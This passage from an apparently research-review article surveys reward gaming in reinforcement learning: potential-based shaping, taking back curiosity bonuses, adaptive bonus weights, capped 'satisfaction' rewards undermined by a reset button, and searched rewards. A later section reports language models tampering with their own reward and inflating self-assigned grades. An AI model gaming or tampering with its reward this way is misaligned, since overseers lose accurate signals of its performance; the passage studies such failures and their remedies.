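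### Has anyone rewarded joint authorship?

No one seems to have published a system that trains on a measure of joint authorship. *Creative Preference Optimization* and MoDA score only the text of a response. CollabLLM came closer by simulating a conversation with someone who wanted to write a document, but its reward didn't measure how much of the document came from each side or what the person learned.

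The nearest example may be *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a language model to comment on a person's story. The reward comes from three learned models that predict how people would rate the comments for priority, specificity and actionability. The person remains the author, so the model can't earn a high reward just by writing a good story itself.

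Like the commenting model in WaltzRL, it could still do its partner's work, since a finished paragraph for Maya to paste in would be specific and easy to act on. The reward depends only on the original story and the comment, so it would be the same whether she pasted the paragraph, ignored it or used it to write a better one herself. The reward would have to depend on her next draft as well to distinguish these cases.

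## Methods that limit gaming, and how they fared in tests

Most of the repairs described so far were designed for a single system, such as the higher novelty threshold in Pokémon Red or the separately written puzzle descriptions in ACES. Other methods work with almost any intrinsic reward, and some come with a proof that the bonus can't change which policy is best at the assigned task. But the proof covers only the best policy, which an agent may never reach in training.

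### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the best-known guarantee in 1999. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall one of the failures that their paper describes, in which a football-playing robot earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In potential-based shaping, the designer instead gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

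F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. Touching the ball gives a reward of γ. Losing contact at the next step gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −γ, so the robot gains nothing by vibrating against the ball.

The same cancellation happens on any path. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the extra rewards are:

| Step | Extra reward | Value after discounting to the start |
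|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

The last column adds up to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel, and the agent can't change Φ(s₀) because it doesn't choose where it starts. But if the episode ends at s₃, the agent could still gain extra reward by finishing in a state with a high potential. Forbes and colleagues credit Grzes (2017) with the remedy of setting the final state's potential to zero. Every path from s₀ then earns the same extra reward, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same. The shaping can still speed up learning, because the agent gets some of its reward before it reaches the goal.

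The guarantee protects the task reward as the designer wrote it, including any loopholes. It would not have stopped Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack agent from hallucinating the Oracle, because the loophole was in the task's own success check.

### Taking a curiosity bonus back

Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't fit this formula because they change as the agent explores. A potential depends only on the state, so a given move always earns the same extra reward. But a bonus for rarely visited squares might be 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third, and a bonus for prediction error depends on everything the predictor has learned so far.

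Forbes and colleagues allow the potential to depend on the whole history. Their basic method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes it all back. If the episode has N steps and F_n is the bonus at step n, counting from 0, then

reward at the last step = −Σ_n F_n / γ^(N − 1 − n)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent receives bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in the first three of four steps. Discounted to the start, they total 1 + 0.45 + 0.27 = 1.72. The agent then loses 2.36 at the last step. That loss is also 1.72 when discounted to the start, so the bonuses add nothing to the return of any policy.

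An agent that foresaw the deduction would have no reason to explore for the bonus. Forbes and colleagues delay the deduction so that the agent follows the bonus for a while, which depends on the agent being slow to learn that doing so brings no net reward.

Their more general method, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus at any later time, as long as it subtracts the full amount exactly once. The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. This is true of prediction error and random network distillation, but not of most empowerment rewards, which depend partly on future actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that GRM works only for tasks that end, and describes a later method, ADOPS, that corrects the reward during training instead of restricting its form.

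Forbes and colleagues tested their methods in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was α/n on the agent's nth visit to a square. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, delaying the goal by one step lowers the return by about 0.005, but staying one step on a newly entered square adds 0.01, so the agent has an incentive to wait. The table shows the average episode length at the end of training in this setting. Episodes stop after 640 steps, so an average near 635 means the agent hardly ever reached the goal.

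| Reward | Steps per episode | Steps without subtracting the average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 634.8 | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 60.5 | – |
| Bonus taken back at the end | 51.8 | 635.9 |
| Bonus taken back after 10 steps | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| Bonus taken back after 1 step | 36.3 | 634.5 |

The best versions reached the goal in about 40% fewer steps than the agent with the ordinary bonus. The middle column shows versions that first subtract the average bonus from each step's bonus. Without this correction, PBIM gives a positive reward at most steps and a large negative one at the last, so the agent can learn to avoid reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The proof covers all the versions in the last three rows, including the two that failed. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so the exact differences may not be repeatable.

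### Adjusting the weight of the bonus

A designer can also keep the bonus as it is and change its weight, β. Forbes and colleagues describe PIES, a 2022 method that lowers the weight to zero during training, so the agent finishes training on the task alone. This removes the incentive to pursue the bonus but also its benefits, so the designer has to decide how long the agent needs it.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, make this adjustment automatic. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest mixed reward, subject to the constraint that

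J_task(policy with the bonus) = J_task(best policy without the bonus)

Training compares a policy that ignores the bonus with one that uses it. If the first earns 8 on the task and the second earns 5, the bonus is hurting performance, so its weight falls. If neither has found any task reward, both earn 0 and the constraint does not lower the weight. This helps when the agent needs to explore, but the agent could also keep watching a noisy television until one of the policies finds the task reward.

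Caron and colleagues point out that using an ordinary mixed reward amounts to maximising task return while requiring the agent to collect at least a set amount of intrinsic reward. That constraint guarantees a minimum of exploration, whereas EIPO's guarantees a minimum of success at the task. Forbes and colleagues object that adjusting the weight on intrinsic reward doesn't generally preserve the best policy, and that EIPO needs an extra network and more computation. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also adapts the weight to the data, reports that most methods still use a fixed, hand-tuned weight.

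### How bonuses changed behaviour in MiniGrid

Researchers usually test a bonus on tasks that an agent can't learn without it. This leaves them with no normal behaviour for comparison. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, therefore chose tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that includes DoorKey, most of which an agent could learn from the task reward alone. They compared three bonuses:

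1. State count pays 1/√N for the Nth time the agent sees a state.
2. Maximum entropy pays the agent for choosing its actions unpredictably.
3. Curiosity is the prediction-error reward of Pathak and colleagues.

They trained agents with each bonus, with and without GRM, ten times on each of five maps, and compared them with agents that had no bonus. To measure changes in behaviour, they added up the differences in how often two agents visited each square. The result is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 2 if they never visit the same square. A value of 0.4 means that the agent spends a fifth of its time in different places. The table shows how far each kind of agent differed from the agents without a bonus, first without GRM and then with it:

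| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agents without a bonus in only five of the twelve cases. This is consistent with the proof, because several policies can be equally good and the agents may not have reached any of them. On two of these maps, the agents without a bonus failed to learn the task in two runs out of ten, so behaving differently from them could be an improvement. In two of the state-count comparisons, on the maps with four rooms and with coloured doors, the researchers also chose a much smaller weight for the version with GRM, which makes GRM's effect harder to isolate.

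Results on task reward were also mixed. In the smaller DoorKey map, all the bonuses helped agents reach the maximum reward sooner, but adding GRM delayed this. In the four-room map, agents with a bonus earned less on average than those without one, except for the agent that combined the maximum-entropy bonus with GRM. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonuses probably distracted the other agents from the task. Only agents with the state-count bonus learned the larger DoorKey map. They did so in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

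### A bounded reward and a reset button

Another way to limit gaming is to cap the total intrinsic reward, so that no amount of gaming can earn more than success at the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this idea with a reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs, which it relieves by seeing a new view, picking up an object and opening a door. Each need h starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's drive D and its reward are

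D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward = D before the step − D after the step

The drive D starts at 0.75. Picking up the key reduces one need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.25, while growing needs produce a negative reward. Without discounting, the intermediate drive values cancel, much as potentials do, and the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no policy can earn more than 0.75. Metoyer proves that this limit also holds with discounting.

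The task reward for solving DoorKey is 1 minus a small time penalty. An agent that takes 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, earns about 0.98. Fast-growing needs can make the intrinsic return negative along the way, so Metoyer checked 200 layouts. In every layout, at every growth rate used in training, some solution earned more than 0.75 in total, so an agent that maximised its reward would solve the task.

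Metoyer then gave the agent a button that reset all its needs to zero. This is reward tampering, because the button changes the reward function's input. The best policy would use the button once or twice and still go to the goal. But the trained agents solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved KeyCorridor, another task with a key and a locked door, in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

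Metoyer warns against saying that the agents learned to tamper by pressing the button. An agent that chose randomly among its seven actions would press it on 14.3% of steps. The agents pressed it on about 6% and 10% of steps in two of the four DoorKey settings, and on 27% and 19% in the other two. Their behaviour remained close to random, yet they kept their needs low and collected 93% to 96% of the maximum intrinsic reward. Metoyer suggests that an almost random policy already gets nearly all the available satisfaction, and that these frequent rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments don't test this explanation.

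Charging for each press restored the task. In this version of DoorKey, agents with neither the satisfaction reward nor the button solved 11 of 20 runs. The table shows the results with the satisfaction reward:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | – |

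The satisfaction reward helped until the agent could satisfy itself, and then it was worse than no intrinsic reward. Metoyer had predicted that agents would solve the task in only 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.1, so the remedy worked better than expected. It requires the designer to know about the button and penalize its use through a reward that the agent can't reset, but a designer who knew that much could often remove the button instead.

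Some agents without the button also gamed the reward in a way that lost them reward. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, the agents often kept dropping the key and picking it up again. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended with this behavior. In replays of agents trained at a still faster rate, the total intrinsic reward was negative because the other two needs stayed high. Designers can therefore miss such behavior if they only work out what an ideal agent would do.

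### Searching for a safer reward

A hand-designed reward may just be a bad one, so Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, had a computer search for a better one. Each candidate reward had four needs, linked to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had three numbers: its importance, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back.

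The search tested 240 candidates, half of them chosen at random and half by CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on combinations like those that have done well. Each candidate served as the intrinsic reward for agents on two training tasks. Its score was the mean area under the learning curve, which is the agents' average success rate over the whole of training, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher. After retesting the best three candidates from each method, Metoyer froze one winner from each and tried both on a larger version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used:

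| Reward | Mean area | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the CMA-ES search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Earlier satisfaction reward | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES winner transferred to the new task, but the earlier satisfaction reward did much better. On this map, the earlier reward counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door, so it contained hints about which events mattered. The CMA-ES winner rewarded opening the first door of any kind, which may have left the agent with no incentive to open the locked one when it got there. On one of the training tasks, where the earlier reward had no such hints, the CMA-ES winner scored higher, 0.349 against 0.073.

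Metoyer then added the reset button to DoorKey. With the button, the CMA-ES winner's mean area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with only the task reward had scored 0.286 in a separate set of runs. The search could not have selected against this failure, because none of its tasks had a button. Metoyer recommends that the search include exploits a designer can foresee, but this would not cover unforeseen ones.

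Both of Metoyer's studies are small preprints that use one learning algorithm, with nearly fixed settings, in toy worlds. They show that a capped reward can fail in this way, but not how often it would in a larger system. Metoyer recorded the predictions before the runs and reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses in the first study failed.

### Other tampering experiments

In most other experiments on tampering, exploiting the reward does increase the agent's score. Metoyer's first study cites two examples. Behzadan and colleagues identified conditions under which agents playing Snake become "addicted" to a drug-like reward, and Osei's agent earned nearly the highest possible score from a cheap sensor without ever achieving the real objective. Potential-based shaping would not help in such cases if the sensor or drug is part of the reward that the shaping preserves.

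Language models have shown related behaviour. Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained in environments they could game may later tamper with their own reward. Africa and Ting found in 2025 that models gave themselves inflated grades when those grades determined their reward. Çağatan and Zhao had language models play text versions of simple safety tests, and during training the models settled on behaviour that brought quick rewards before they had discovered safer alternatives. Encouraging more random behaviour didn't solve this, because slight encouragement had no effect and strong encouragement made training unstable. Çağatan and Zhao's result is the closest of these to Metoyer's, although in at least one of their tests the exploit also earned more reward than the intended behaviour.

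### When there is no task to protect

All the guarantees about the best policy are relative to the task reward. If the intrinsic reward is the goal itself, the task reward is zero everywhere and every policy is equally good at the task. Potential-based shaping preserves this tie, and PBIM takes back everything the agent has earned for exploring. PIES would end with no reward. EIPO's constraint would always hold, since every policy earns 0, so the agent could maximise the intrinsic reward in any way.

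A cap on the intrinsic reward would still apply, but it limits only how much reward the agent can get. Pressing the reset button gives the agent nearly the full amount immediately, and no task would offer a larger reward to draw it away. A penalty for each press would still discourage tampering, provided the designer knows which action to penalize.

Caron and colleagues' proof that a bonus for information gain eventually fades also still holds, because it is about the agent's beliefs and not about a task. But it doesn't ensure that the agent learns as much as it could before the bonus fades. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines agents that maximise intrinsic rewards perfectly. In its example, an agent with a count-based bonus skips an inspection whenever it plans far enough ahead, and an agent rewarded for surprise keeps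 a random display switched on even though it knows the display is random. The paper's wider result, as summarised in Metoyer's first study, is that agents maximising novelty, prediction error, empowerment or even information gain can all learn less than they might have.

Looking further ahead doesn't fix the count-based bonus. If an agent earns 1/√N the Nth time it sees the same thing, its total is about 200 after 10,000 sightings and about 2,000 after a million. The total grows without limit, while the average per step shrinks towards zero. Viteri and colleagues show that in their model every policy has an infinite total and a long-run average of zero, so neither figure can be used to tell an agent that investigates its world from one that ignores it.

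### Independent judges, fresh evaluation and stopping early

Without a task reward, the designer has to check the agent with a method not used in training. The easiest option is an independent judge. This worked in ACES, where the puzzles were also more varied when measured with models that had played no part in the search. But a second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Several successive GPT models rated Heilig's literary nonsense highly, so replacing one of them with another would not have exposed the problem.

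New rounds of human evaluation have caught errors that earlier human ratings missed. For example, reviewers gave language models' research ideas lower scores after seeing them carried out. Evaluators need enough time, which the participants in Wen and colleagues' study lacked. They also need to be asked the right question, and users in the trial of GPT-4o's sycophantic update were not.

Repeating a test can correct an inflated score, even without human judges. Metoyer's search chose its finalists from only three training runs on each task. When Metoyer repeated the test with ten new runs, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, in one case from 0.707 to 0.587. Their first scores were probably lucky, since picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor lucky ones. However, all three finalists from the random search scored higher in the retest, which luck alone doesn't explain.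 The random search's winner ended up ahead, at 0.632 to 0.596.

Stopping training early helps when an agent improves before it starts gaming, as Shafayat and colleagues' language model did. There was no good moment to stop training Metoyer's agents with the reset button, because most of them never learned the task. Of the 77 that reached the goal at some point and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it.

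Stopping early can even preserve gaming that would have disappeared with more training. In KeyCorridor without the button, agents went through a phase of picking up the key repeatedly, with a median peak of 8 to 28 pickups per episode, depending on the setting. By the end of training, they picked it up once or twice, and all of them solved the task. A designer can distinguish such a phase from a lasting failure only by measuring success separately. If the agent's goal is understanding, the designer needs a test of understanding, which becomes another proxy if the designer repeatedly uses it to decide when to stop.
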